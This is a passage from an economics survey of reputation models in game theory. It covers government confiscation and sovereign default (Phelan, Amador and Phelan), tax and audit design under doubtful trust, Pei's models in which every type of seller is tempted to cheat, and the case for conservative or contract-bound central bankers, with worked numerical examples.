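In the first two rows some households produce and others do not, so producing and staying idle must be equally good for them. The overall chance of confiscation is therefore one half. Right after a betrayal, households think there is a 90 percent chance that the government is an opportunist, so an opportunist must confiscate with probability 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If the government then behaves well, its reputation rises by Bayes' rule from 0.10 to 0.10/0.5 = 0.20. Allowing for a possible change of government makes it 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26.

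One period later, the chance that the government is an opportunist has fallen to 74 percent. To keep the overall chance of confiscation at one half, an opportunist must now confiscate with probability 0.5/0.74, or 0.68. An opportunist becomes more likely to confiscate as its reputation improves, but households see no change in the risk because the government is less likely to be an opportunist. A similar offset kept expected inflation constant in Barro's model, but the policymaker's indifference determined that level, whereas the households' indifference determines the chance of confiscation here.

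The share of households that produce must in turn leave the opportunist indifferent. It gives next period a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since it discounts the future and also has a 10 percent chance of losing power. Let m be the share producing right after a betrayal and n the share one period later. By confiscating now, the opportunist takes an extra 0.5m. By waiting, it can confiscate n next period instead of m. The same comparison applies one period later, when waiting allows it to confiscate everyone's output:

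0.5m = 0.81(n − m) and 0.5n = 0.81(1 − m).

These equations give m = 0.50 and n = 0.81. After two periods of good conduct everybody produces, and the extra gain from confiscating reaches 0.5. Production cannot rise any further, so waiting is worth no more than it was one period earlier, about 0.40, and an opportunist confiscates for certain.

The example reproduces all three patterns. Confiscation is unpredictable, production takes two periods to recover, and the risk of another confiscation falls from 50 percent right after one to 10 percent after three periods without one. In the long run, the government confiscates in about one period in three.

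Phelan proved that no other Markov perfect equilibrium exists. Just after a betrayal, production can be neither zero nor complete, for the reasons that ruled out constant betrayal and constant good conduct. Households must therefore be indifferent about producing, which fixes the opportunist's chance of confiscating and so the reputation it will have next period if it behaves well. The same argument applies at that reputation and at each later one until reputation passes one half. If production fell to zero, the opportunist would have had no reason to wait. If everyone produced, the reward for waiting would have to grow forever, which is impossible because the government can never take more than everyone's output. Once reputation passes one half, households produce even though every opportunist confiscates.

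### When good governments are very rare

Suppose an opportunist is replaced by a low-tax government only once in 1,000 periods, while a low-tax government still has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each period. Low-tax governments are then in power only about 1 percent of the time. After a betrayal, trust recovers fully only after ten periods in a row without confiscation. Each period has an even chance of ending in confiscation, so fewer than one recovery in 1,000 succeeds. Yet about 44 percent of households produce immediately after a betrayal. That share stays the same however rare low-tax governments become, but it would be zero if households knew there were none.

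As in the chain-store game, a tiny doubt has a large effect. The effect is less comforting here, because the doubt keeps people producing a good deal even though their government confiscates in almost every other period.

Phelan points out that the result also depends on the Markov restriction, under which households respond only to the government's current reputation and to nothing else in its past. Without it, households in the same example could refuse to produce for ten periods after every betrayal, whatever the government did in the meantime, and then all produce for as long as it did not confiscate. The fear of another ten idle periods would stop it from confiscating. As good governments became rarer, the idle phase would grow longer and the government's payoff would fall towards zero, as if it had no reputation, so the small doubt would no longer help.

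Another shortcoming Phelan named is that trust in the model only rises between betrayals, while in reality it sometimes falls before a government has done anything wrong. He conjectured that trust would also fall this way in the model if households could see how badly the government needed money, because a looming fiscal crisis would then scare them.

### Serial defaulters and countries that graduate

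Phelan later applied the idea to foreign debt. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan 2018, published in a journal in 2021) starts from several facts that standard models have trouble explaining together. Some countries default repeatedly. Countries that have defaulted recently pay high interest rates even on small debts, a pattern economists call debt intolerance. Some countries eventually "graduate" and borrow cheaply. Mexico, which has not defaulted since the 1980s, may be one of them. Defaults are also hard to predict, and sometimes happen while lenders are still willing to lend more.

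In the model, a committed government cannot default and borrows according to a fixed rule. An opportunistic government follows the same rule, because borrowing differently would reveal that it is opportunistic, and decides only when to default. A default wipes out the debt and reduces the government's reputation to zero.

In Amador and Phelan's example, lenders discount at 1 percent a year, an opportunist gives way to a committed government with a 1 percent chance each year, and the reverse happens with a 2 percent chance. Their equations then imply roughly the following:

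| Years since the last default | Debt as a share of annual output | Interest rate | Reputation | Yearly risk of default, as lenders see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14.5% | 0 | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 13.1% | 0.17 | 13% |
| 20 | 38% | 8.9% | 0.57 | 10% |
| 30 | 75% | 3.5% | 0.98 | 4% |
| More than 31 | 78% and rising | 3.0% | 1 | 2% |

Debt makes default more tempting, so an opportunist is willing to wait only if it can borrow on better terms as its debt grows. By year 31 every opportunist has defaulted, a point Amador and Phelan (2021) call the graduation date. Lenders then know that the government is committed, and the remaining risk is that an opportunist takes over and defaults at once.

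Lenders in this model see the risk of default fall steadily from the start, whereas Phelan's households see no change in the risk while trust is recovering. An opportunist's own chance of defaulting rises as before, from 14 percent a year initially to 23 percent after 20 years. Graduation is also rare. With these numbers, a country that has just defaulted has only about a 4 percent chance of lasting 31 years without another default.

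Bulow and Rogoff had argued that a country free to default would never repay more than it receives in new loans merely to protect its reputation. In Amador and Phelan's model, the opportunist's new loans always exceed its payments, by about 0.3 percent of output a year in this example, and it defaults before that changes. Only committed governments make net repayments, and lenders lend because they may be dealing with one.

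The model fits the broad pattern of default histories, but it was designed to do so, and lasting differences between countries in institutions or income stability could also make some of them default repeatedly. The fit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model also keeps the shortcoming that Phelan admitted in 2006: bond prices rise steadily until the day of a default, so lenders never become nervous beforehand. Amador and Phelan did examine changes in income, but nobody in the model anticipates them. After a permanent fall in income, an opportunist may default immediately, with a probability that grows with the size of the fall. A rise in income rules out default for a while.

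### Why larger losses for lenders cost more

Most defaults are partial. The country cuts what it owes by some percentage, called a "haircut". Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch compiled data on haircuts and found in 2013 that countries which imposed larger ones paid higher interest rates afterwards. This is surprising because a larger haircut leaves a country with less debt, which should make it better able to repay.

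*Reputation and Partial Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) explains why a government's reputation suffers more from a larger haircut, the share of the debt that lenders lose. In the model, misfortune sometimes forces a committed government into a partial default, and an opportunistic government can imitate such a default at any size. If all haircuts did the same damage to its reputation, the opportunist would always choose the largest, and lenders would come to see only large ones as a sign of opportunism. In equilibrium, larger haircuts must therefore do more damage, by just enough to offset the benefit of owing less.

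In effect, a haircut returns a country to the time when it owed only the reduced amount. If the figures in the table above still applied, a country in year 30 that cut its debt from 75 to 38 percent of output would be back where it was in year 20, and its interest rate would rise from 3.5 to 8.9 percent. If it cut the debt to 10 percent, the rate would rise to 13.1 percent.

Earlier quantitative models predicted low interest rates after a default, because the country had little debt left. Amador and Phelan cite at least one rival explanation, that governments may bargain harder in recessions and so impose larger haircuts when a further default is more likely. Their own model holds output constant, so its explanation relies on reputation alone.

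### When a high tax may be justified

In Phelan's model, only an opportunist ever takes everything. Real governments sometimes need a lot of money for a war or a banking crisis, and citizens may be unable to tell whether the need is genuine. Acharya, Grillo and Pei studied this case in *Building Trust in Government* (2021), assuming that the government's type never changes.

Suppose a citizen can invest 0.25 to produce 1, and in normal times the government can take half or all of it. In one period out of ten there is a crisis, in which both sides prefer high taxes. If the government doesn't have enough money in a crisis, it loses 1 and the citizen loses 0.5. Only the government knows at the time whether there is a crisis. Citizens find out afterwards if the government lacked the money to deal with it, but they can't tell a crisis that it handled well from confiscation.

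If citizens could see crises, they could trust a patient government in every period, and it would earn 0.45 on average. When only the government can see them, even a justified high tax must reduce citizens' trust, or the government would levy one every time. A high tax gains it an extra 0.5 in normal times, so each one must reduce its later payoffs by 0.5. The government loses this amount after real crises too, so its average falls to at most 0.40, and citizens invest in at most 91 percent of periods.

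More severe crises reduce welfare but increase trust, because a government that fears being caught without money is more careful to keep citizens investing. Frequent crises can make trust impossible. For example, if the normal tax is 20 percent and the government loses only 0.25 from a mishandled crisis, trust is impossible when crises occur in more than about 27 percent of periods. If it loses 1 or more, a patient government can win some trust however common crises are.

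If citizens think that the government may be a benevolent type that levies high taxes only in crises, then with the first set of numbers, the most that a very patient opportunist can earn rises from 0.40 to about 0.56, and citizens can invest in about 96 percent of periods. This is more than the opportunist could earn if crises were public, because when citizens can't see crises, a high tax doesn't prove that the government is an opportunist. It can occasionally confiscate and then repair its reputation with low taxes. But as in the purchase game, reputation does not rule out the worst outcome, in which citizens never invest.

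### Audits that backfire

Lukyanov and Ly (2026) found in *The Fiscal Alibi* that an obvious remedy, checking whether the government needed the money, can make citizens worse off. In their two-period model, an honest government levies exactly what it needs. An opportunist either takes everything or demands a sum that an honest government might have needed. It does not imitate very small demands, because they bring in too little. Larger demands arouse more suspicion.

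In one of their examples, half of governments are honest, and an honest government's needs are spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.35, on a scale where output would be 1 if nobody feared confiscation. An opportunist disguises its demand as an honest one 29 percent of the time and otherwise confiscates. If honest needs range from 0.05 to 0.45, with the same average, it disguises its demand 33 percent of the time, because less predictable honest spending gives it better cover.

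An audit in this model exposes an opportunist after it has collected the money but recovers none of it. The prospect of an audit makes hiding less worthwhile, so the opportunist takes more right away. Citizens lose in the first period and gain in the second, when they can better tell whether the government is honest. In the example with the wider range of needs, the loss outweighs the gain, so even free audits do harm. In another example, where 70 percent of governments are honest and audits are free, auditing about 30 percent of levies is best. Fines or the recovery of stolen money would strengthen the case for auditing, but Lukyanov and Ly left them out to isolate the effect of reputation.

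*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026) reports a similarly surprising result for an administrator who funds the same agency year after year. The administrator audits the agency regularly until it passes an inspection, and only occasionally after that. An agency that fails gets no more money. If audits become cheaper, the administrator wants to be surer of an agency before auditing it less often, so opportunists find it harder to pass.

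Suppose half of agencies are honest, each audited project has an even chance of inspection, and the discount factor is 0.9. Reducing the cost of an audit from 10 to 5 percent of a project's value then lowers the share of opportunistic agencies that pass from 11 to 5 percent. Those that pass still complete 78 percent of their projects, because they cheat only when there is no audit. Cheaper audits therefore reduce the share of all potential projects that agencies complete in the long run from 54 to 52 percent. The administrator is still better off, because she spends less on audits and on agencies that would steal the money.

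### Rules that expose the government too early

Regional governments borrow too much if they expect the central government to bail them out. In 2020, Alessandro Dovis and Rishabh Kirpalani found that a rule limiting regional debt can lead to more debt than having no rule if the central government's reputation is low enough. Punishing regions that break the rule is costly, so an opportunistic central government may let the first violation go unpunished. This reveals that it is not committed, which it could have hidden for longer without the rule, and the regions then borrow freely. Committed governments may adopt such rules anyway, because enforcing them shows that they are committed.

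In a second article, published in 2021, Dovis and Kirpalani asked how strict a rule should be when people are unsure whether the policymaker will follow it. If her reputation is not too high, the best rule is the strictest one that even an opportunist would obey. An opportunist would break a stricter rule and reveal herself, and in many economies people behave better while they remain uncertain about her. Barro had wondered whether his committed policymaker should aim for a little inflation instead of none. Dovis and Kirpalani give a different reason for leniency, which is that an opportunist is willing to imitate a lenient policy.

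### How much a doubtful government should tax

Phelan took the tax rate as given, while Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2025), in *Optimal Taxation under Imperfect Trust*, took people's trust as given and asked what tax rate would be best for them. In their model, an honest government turns all revenue into public services and an opportunistic one steals it. In their simplest example, the best tax rate is 1 − 1/(θY), where θ is the probability that the government is honest and Y is output. If Y is 2, the best rate is 50 percent with complete trust (θ = 1) and 37.5 percent when θ is 0.8. When θ is one half or less, it is best not to tax at all, even though people value public services.

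A September 2025 version of their work on delegated spending extended this to many periods, with governments whose type can change without citizens seeing it. Citizens receive a noisy report on public services, which becomes more informative as the government spends more. In the numerical example, an honest government that spends almost nothing gets a good report 20 percent of the time, and an opportunist never does. If each spends 1 unit, the honest government gets a good report 60 percent of the time and the opportunist 5 percent. Taxing therefore also gives citizens information about the government, and it can be worthwhile at a somewhat lower level of trust than in the one-period model. The best tax rises after a good report and falls after a bad one. Reputation helps citizens judge the government in this version but doesn't restrain it, because opportunists steal whatever the consequences.

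In *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (2026), Lukyanov and Ly let the opportunist respond to the tax, and found that a higher tax on capital can encourage investment. Suppose a project pays 100 and an executive who seizes the payment would lose future opportunities worth 60. If the tax is 30 percent, 70 is left, and an opportunist seizes it. If the tax is 45 percent, only 55 is left, so she doesn't. Investors who think she is as likely to be committed as opportunistic expect 35 under the lower tax and 55 under the higher one.

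This example holds the value of her reputation fixed. In the full model, as good conduct becomes more common, it earns an opportunist less trust, which weakens the effect. Lukyanov and Ly show that shifting taxes from labour to capital, with total revenue unchanged, still makes seizure less likely, provided that the executive was already randomising and the tax on labour is not so high that raising it would bring in less money. Whether investment also rises depends on how much investors gain from the greater safety. The argument also requires that the executive cannot take the tax revenue, since otherwise collecting the money as a tax would protect nobody.

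## Models in which every type is tempted, 2012 to 2026

In most of the models so far, people trust a player because she might be unable to misbehave. Barro's committed policymaker never inflates, and Phelan's low-tax government never confiscates. Pei objects that every real seller or government faces some temptation, and that economists assume how the incorruptible type behaves instead of explaining it. In Vickers's model, both policymakers gain from surprise inflation, but one can prove her type in a single period. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei asks how much a reputation is worth in a long relationship if every type would like to cheat.

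### A chance of honesty that never runs out

Other economists kept the incorruptible type and looked for conditions that would prevent the outcome Cripps and colleagues had found, in which noisy signals eventually expose an opportunist. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) assumes that the seller is sometimes replaced without buyers seeing it. In the earlier example of this result, a new seller takes over in 1 percent of periods, and buyers always believe there is at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that the current seller is committed.

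This minimum limits how long distrust can last in the product-choice game. Suppose buyers see effort perfectly, and a seller with the worst possible record works hard for the next 100 periods. Buyers must have given this run a probability of at least 0.0001 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, since a committed seller might just have arrived and stay throughout. Each buyer who orders the standard product thinks high effort has at most an even chance, so his belief contributes a factor of at most one half to the probability of the run. So there can be at most 14 such buyers in a run of 100 periods, and at most 27 in a run of 1,000.

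With a discount factor of 0.99, this guarantees the seller an average payoff of about 1.70 after every history, compared with 2 if buyers knew she was committed. With a discount factor of 0.999, the guarantee is about 1.94.

Mailath and Samuelson point out that the result depends on how patience and the rate of replacement change together. If a new seller took over only once in a million periods, the guarantee at a discount factor of 0.99 would fall to about 1.47, and it would eventually disappear if replacement became even rarer. But if the players meet more often, the seller discounts less between meetings while replacement becomes rarer, and the guarantee approaches 2.

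### Sellers who differ only in their costs

Pei returned to the trust game of the first section and removed the incorruptible type, so every seller prefers low effort once a buyer has trusted her. Sellers differ only in their cost of high effort, which is fixed. Buyers cannot see this cost, but they see the outcome of every past sale.

Let γ be the smallest chance of high effort at which a buyer is willing to trust, c/(b + c), and let θ₁ be the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. Pei proved that the highest payoff a patient seller with cost θ can reach is

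(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁).

The first factor is the seller's Stackelberg payoff, and the second is a number less than 1 that is the same for every type. According to Pei's first theorem, no Nash equilibrium gives a sufficiently patient seller noticeably more than the product of the two, and a single equilibrium can bring every type close to her maximum.

With b = c = 1 and possible costs of 0.2 and 0.6, γ is one half and the second factor is 0.8/0.9. The formula then gives these figures:

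| Highest average payoff | Seller with cost 0.2 | Seller with cost 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers know her cost | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Buyers do not know her cost | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| She can commit | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Secrecy raises the high-cost seller's payoff by more than half. It doesn't help the low-cost seller, who has no better type to imitate.

The figure of 0.62 comes from two limits. Let h be the share of periods in which buyers trust the high-cost seller and she works hard, and l the share in which they trust her and she does not, with later periods counting for less. Her payoff is 0.4h + l. A low-cost seller who copied her would get 0.8h + l, which cannot exceed 0.8, the most a low-cost seller can earn. Buyers also learn to predict the seller's behaviour in all but a limited number of periods, and they trust her only if she is at least as likely to work hard as not, so h must be at least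 l. Within these limits, her payoff is highest when h = l = 4/9, which gives her 1.4 × 4/9, or about 0.62. Buyers stay away in the remaining ninth of periods.

The first limit does not apply in models with a commitment type, because that type never considers copying another. Without that limit, h and l could both be one half, and the seller would get her full Stackelberg payoff of 0.70.

The probability of the low-cost type does not appear in the formula. Even if only one seller in a thousand has a cost of 0.2, a patient enough high-cost seller can reach 0.62. If buyers thought a cost of 0.01 was possible, she could reach almost 0.70. Every seller would still prefer to cheat, but all types could get nearly what they would get if they could commit.

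The same method applies to governments that all gain from expropriating investors. Suppose a government's payoff is 1 from a low tax and either 1.2 or 1.6 from expropriation, depending on the government's type, and investors invest only if the chance of a low tax is at least even. The type that gets 1.6 from expropriation can then average 1.18, but could get only 1 if investors knew its type.

### Cheating many times without giving the secret away

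To earn more than 0.40 on average, the high-cost seller has to repeatedly cheat buyers who trust her, and each time they learn something about her cost. Pei solves this problem with an equilibrium in which the low-cost seller cheats almost as often, so buyers learn little each time.

Suppose buyers initially believe there is a 50 percent chance that the seller has a low cost. In one version of the equilibrium, a low-cost seller works hard with probability 0.505 and a high-cost seller with probability 0.495. Buyers therefore expect high effort half the time and are willing to trust her. A good delivery raises the seller's reputation only from 50 to 50.5 percent, and a betrayal lowers it only to 49.5 percent, after which she can rebuild it.

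Slow learning also lets her cheat more often. With steps of this size, her reputation holds up in the long run if she works hard in a little over 51 percent of periods. If the steps were ten times as large, she would have to work hard in 63 percent of periods, because making up a percentage loss takes a larger percentage gain.

The high-cost seller cheats for certain when her reputation is so high that one more good delivery would convince buyers that her cost is low. The low-cost seller still cheats with a probability of about 45 percent at that point, so cheating is only weak evidence of high cost. For example, it would lower the high-cost seller's reputation only from 97.5 percent to about 95 percent.

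The learning phase ends and a final phase begins when the seller uses up her limited allowance of betrayals, or when a good delivery proves that she has the low cost. In the final phase, buyers trust her in some periods and stay away in others, following a fixed pattern. Both types work hard whenever buyers trust them, since a single betrayal would end trust for good, so buyers learn nothing more about her cost. A seller who cheats too much early on reaches the final phase sooner and earns less in it, so she does not cheat every time.

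The allowance has to be limited because even a low-cost seller would earn more than 0.8 if she could cheat forever. Every low-cost seller would then cheat all the time, and buyers would have no reason to trust a seller they believed had low costs. Even so, the expected length of the learning phase grows without limit as the seller becomes more patient.

In Phelan's model, by contrast, a single confiscation reduces the government's reputation to its minimum, and the cycle of betrayal and recovery never ends. Pei cites studies of online markets in which one recent complaint hardly affects a seller with many good ratings. The postcard experiment on eBay fits this pattern, but Cabral and Hortacsu found that sales growth fell sharply after a seller's first negative rating.

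In this equilibrium, both types must randomise with exact probabilities even though they are indifferent between their options, the difficulty Barro raised about his own model. Pei offers a version that makes this less strange. A worker chooses how much effort to make, and the chance of a good result rises in proportion to that effort. Half effort then has the same effect as tossing a coin between full effort and none, so the worker does not have to randomise, but must still be indifferent between levels of effort.

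### What a seller's record should look like

Pei's other two theorems concern conduct in the equilibria that are best for the seller. One implies that no type behaves the same way in every period or is always indifferent between high and low effort. If some type were always indifferent, types with higher costs would always cheat and types with lower costs would always work hard. Buyers would soon recognise a seller who always cheated and stop buying. If instead all the lower-cost types always worked hard, the indifferent seller would reveal that she was not one of them the first time she cheated, and she would lose the benefit of keeping her cost secret.

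This casts doubt on a type that many earlier results used, the seller who randomizes between her actions with the same probabilities in every period. Pei shows that a rational seller would behave this way only if she had no cost of effort and no benefit from sales.

The last theorem limits how often each type works hard. When γ is one half, every type except the highest-cost type must work hard at least as often as she cheats, and every type except the lowest-cost type must cheat at least as often as she works hard. A third type with a cost of 0.4 would be subject to both limits. She would work hard in 4/9 of periods, cheat in 4/9 and be distrusted in 1/9, and would earn 0.71.

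These limits hold for every course of action that is optimal for the seller, so a researcher could in principle test them on one long record. But the test assumes that the market has settled on an equilibrium that is nearly the best one for the seller, and the theory does not explain why it would. The limits also imply, oddly, that the share of periods in which buyers stay away from the middle type depends on the lowest cost that buyers consider possible, not on her own cost.

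### How often an imitator keeps faith

A seller who could build a reputation by always working hard need not do so. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, studied a patient opportunist whom buyers may mistake for a type who always works hard. In their product-choice game, trust is worth 1 to the seller, high effort for a trusting buyer costs her k, and buyers trust her if the chance of high effort is at least γ. They found that the share of periods in which she works hard can be anything between

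γ(1 − k)/(1 − γk)

and 1. With γ = 0.5 and k = 0.4, the minimum is 37.5 percent. By always working hard she could secure nearly 0.6. She gets the same amount if buyers trust her in three quarters of periods and she works hard in half of those, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A commitment type can therefore determine what a patient seller earns and still leave her conduct wide open.

The formula implies that a tax on the product that requires trust, or a subsidy for the one that does not, raises the minimum share of high effort by making buyers harder to persuade. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, that minimum rises from 37.5 to about 71 percent. In the chain-store game, a subsidy for rivals who enter likewise makes the chain fight more often in the worst case. But if the subsidy exceeds what a rival loses in a price war, every rival enters whatever the chain does, and the chain stops fighting.

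Li and Pei also applied the result to capital taxation. Let t be the normal tax rate and c the cost of an investment that produces 1. The largest share of periods in which the government chooses to expropriate is

1 − [t/(1 − t)] × [c/(1 − c)].

With a normal tax rate of 50 percent and a cost of 0.25, as in the example from Phelan's model, this maximum is two thirds of periods. In half of those periods nobody has invested, so the government takes investors' output in one period out of three. If the normal tax rate were 60 percent, the maximum would fall to one half. The government would have less to gain from expropriation, and citizens would need a better chance of the normal rate before they invested.

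### Buyers who learn from other buyers

The results of Fudenberg and Levine require buyers to know a lot about the seller's past, but in many markets they mostly see what other people buy. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, assumed that each buyer sees all earlier buyers' choices but only the seller's last few actions. If the chance that the seller is committed is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which an opportunist gains nothing from reputation, however patient she is and however many recent actions buyers can see.

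Suppose each buyer sees only the latest delivery. Trust is worth 2 per period to a seller who works hard, and working hard without trust costs her 1. While distrust lasts, a buyer never trusts after low effort, and trusts with a small probability r after high effort. The first purchase convinces everybody, and trust then lasts. The seller is willing to work hard during the period of distrust if

r × 2δ/(1 − δ) = 1.

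The value of r is 1 in 18 when the discount factor δ is 0.9, and 1 in 198 when δ is 0.99. A more patient seller is willing to work hard for a smaller chance of winning trust, so buyers can respond more slowly. Her losses while waiting fully offset her later gains.

Pei suggests this may be why distrust has persisted in some markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder in developing countries. In the model, such distrust can last, but other explanations would also fit these markets.

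It also suggests a remedy. Suppose a regulator inspects 10 percent of the products on sale and certifies the good ones. A buyer who sees an unforgeable certificate will buy however suspicious he was, and later buyers learn from his purchase. Publishing a list of the bad products is much less effective. If a buyer thinks a product has a 20 percent chance of being good, its absence from the list raises that chance only to about 22 percent.

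A seller can benefit from a reputation even when buyers have short memories. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), Pei studied buyers who know little about the seller's past and don't know the exact order of events. He found that buyers get the best possible outcome in every equilibrium if and only if their memories are short enough. Reputation is under greater threat when sellers can delete their records. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), he found that being able to erase records at a cost slows reputation building so much that it wipes out the returns, even if only a small fraction of firms can supply low quality and erase their records.

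### A reputation for keeping one's word

A promise of high effort in every period can be too rigid. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a firm that announces what it will do each period. An honest firm freely chooses what to announce but always does what it announced, while an opportunistic firm can do something else. The paper cites First Boston, an investment bank that lost more than a dozen managing directors after it paid lower bonuses than it had promised.

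In one example, a firm that works hard for a trusting customer gains 1 when its costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. If costs are low 80 percent of the time, a firm with a reputation for always working hard earns 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, on average. A firm whose promises customers believe can instead promise to work hard only when its costs are low, and earns 0.8 on average.

Honesty alone does not guarantee this, because customers may take any promise of high effort as a sign of an opportunist. Honest firms then promise only low effort, nobody buys, and both types earn nothing. This bad equilibrium disappears if customers know that firms sometimes have no choice of effort, for example because a contractor is ill or an inspector is present. An honest firm that can provide only high effort has to announce it, so customers can no longer treat the announcement as proof of opportunism. If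 firms can provide only high effort in 1 percent of periods and only low effort in another 1 percent, a very patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of about 0.78.

### What each approach can rule out

To rule out the bad equilibrium, Fudenberg and colleagues still rely on a type that cannot lie. Similarly, in the product-choice game, a small chance that the seller is a type who always works hard rules out lasting distrust if she is patient. In Pei's model every type can cheat, so distrust can last. If no buyer ever trusts the seller and every type would cheat, nobody has a reason to change. His theorems therefore set an upper limit on what a reputation can be worth, rather than a lower one.

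Pei's approach cannot rule out distrust in the trust game, but neither can commitment types. It is at a disadvantage only in games such as Barro's, where a player can prove herself while others distrust her. Its advantage is that it explains how the type that others imitate behaves, and how that behaviour changes with costs and patience.

The two approaches are less different than they look, because commitment types can also be rational. Mailath and Samuelson note that a commitment type can be a rational player who gets a payoff of 1 from her favourite action and 0 from any other, whatever happens next. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, proved that any finitely repeated game with commitment types is equivalent to one in which players are only unsure of each other's payoffs. It is harder to say whether anybody has the tastes that commitment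 types require. Pei's sellers all rank the outcomes of a sale in the same order, which is easier to believe.

### When people misjudge commitment

In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) studied how far the guarantees from commitment types extend when a player acts on private information. Citizens may see how often a tax office audits firms, for example, but not the tips it receives, so they cannot tell whether it audits the suspicious ones. They found that when higher actions are worth more to the player after higher signals, she can secure her Stackelberg payoff if and only if her ideal strategy pairs higher actions with higher signals. A tax office that gains most from auditing suspicious firms would meet this condition. For any given number of audits, it does best to choose those firms, so people can infer how it chooses from how often it audits.

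Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, found a more serious weakness. In the earlier example with noisy reports, high effort brings a good report two thirds of the time and low effort one third, and a patient opportunist can secure a payoff of almost 2 instead of 1 because buyers are unsure of her type. Vong proved that if buyers wrongly believe a committed seller gets good reports 67 percent of the time instead of 66.7, a very patient opportunist can get no more than 1 in any equilibrium.

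This is because no seller can achieve 67 percent. Even if she always works hard, her record fits an opportunist who always works hard slightly better than it fits the buyers' idea of a committed seller, so it counts against her in the long run.

With so small an error, however, buyers would learn very slowly. If they began 90 percent sure that the seller was committed, they would need about 175,000 sales to become 90 percent sure that she was not, even if they expected opportunists to work hard every time. If they expected 70 percent good reports from a committed seller, they would need only about 1,700 sales. Tiny errors therefore matter only to extremely patient sellers, but moderate ones could matter in practice.

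Some mistakes by buyers do little harm. Suppose the committed type works hard 60 percent of the time and gets 53 percent good reports, but buyers expect 55 percent. An opportunist can reach 55 percent by working hard 65 percent of the time, so she can still build a reputation. Buyers' mistakes can also help her. In a 2012 model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson, buyers wrongly assume that every seller follows a fixed habit. A patient opportunist works hard until they trust her, then just often enough to keep their trust, and earns nearly her Stackelberg payoff.

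Vong's result is most worrying where people hold a committed player to a standard nobody could meet. A central bank committed to low inflation cannot prevent every temporary rise in prices after a supply disruption, but citizens may treat each rise as evidence that the bank was never committed.

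## Independent central banks and the record of inflation, 1985 to 2026

Few governments have relied on reputation alone to keep inflation low. From the late 1980s, many governments changed the law to stop ministers from setting interest rates. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, calls this an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution" and dates its practical end to the Bank of England Act of 1998. By then, economists had been arguing for more than a decade about how a government should choose and reward the people it puts in charge of monetary policy.

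### A central banker who worries too much about inflation

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People expect less inflation from her, so she delivers less, but she also does less to steady output after a shock.

Suppose that each point of surprise inflation raises output by one point, and that shocks, such as a jump in the oil price, move output by 3 points in a typical year (their standard deviation). Firms and workers settle wages before the shock, and the central banker acts after it. Society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between output and a target 2 points above its normal level. A central banker who gives inflation w times the weight she gives output then produces average inflation of 2/w percent and offsets a share 1/(1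 + w) of each shock. These are the results, leaving out a loss of 4 that is the same in every row:

| Weight on inflation | Average inflation | Typical swing in output | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 2% | 1.5 points | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0 points | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.5 points | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3.0 points | 9.0 |
| Binding rule that responds to shocks | 0% | 1.5 points | 4.5 |

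The best weight on inflation here is about 2.3. A central banker who cares only about inflation does more harm than one who shares society's tastes, because she lets every shock pass fully through to output. Rogoff proved that the best weight is always larger than society's but finite.

### Fines for inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a theoretical way to avoid this trade-off. The government appoints someone with ordinary tastes and ties her pay to inflation. In the example, a fine equivalent to 4 units of loss for each point of inflation lowers the rate she chooses by 2 points on average. Since the fine per point is the same whatever the shock, it does not change how she responds to shocks. The last row of the table shows the outcome. The government can calculate the fine from inflation alone, without knowing what the shock was.

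Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that an inflation target can have the same effect as a fine. If society wants zero inflation and discretion would produce 2 percent, the government should tell the central bank to aim for minus 2 percent. The bank will then overshoot its target by 2 points on average, so inflation will average zero. This works only if shocks to unemployment fade quickly. If they persist, the inflation bias varies over time, and a constant target cannot remove it.

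Herrendorf and Lockwood defend Rogoff's proposal in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* because of a similar difficulty. Suppose wage setters can see part of a shock before they settle wages. If they know that output will be 2 points below normal, they expect the central banker to try to offset the shortfall, so they demand higher wages. Discretion then produces 4 percent inflation instead of 2, and Walsh's fixed fine removes only half of it. If the central banker also gives inflation double weight, the remaining 2 percent falls to 1.

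New Zealand came closest to adopting such a contract. Under a 1989 law, the government and the governor of the central bank agree on an inflation target, and the government can dismiss a governor who misses it. Inflation had already fallen from about 16 percent in 1987 to about 6 percent when the law passed. It fell to very low levels soon afterwards, but the law cannot account for most of the decline.

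All these proposals assume that the danger is too much inflation. When interest rates are already near zero, a central bank may instead need people to expect more inflation. *Optimal contracts and inflation targets revisited* (2024) reconsiders how to design central banks when expected inflation can be either too high or too low. A flat fine for inflation works poorly in those conditions because it makes a promise of higher inflation harder to believe.

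### Who enforces the contract?

Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a government bound by nothing can also break its contract with the central bank. A year later, in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, he argued that the problem applies to the government and the central bank taken together, so a contract between them does not remove the motive for inflation.

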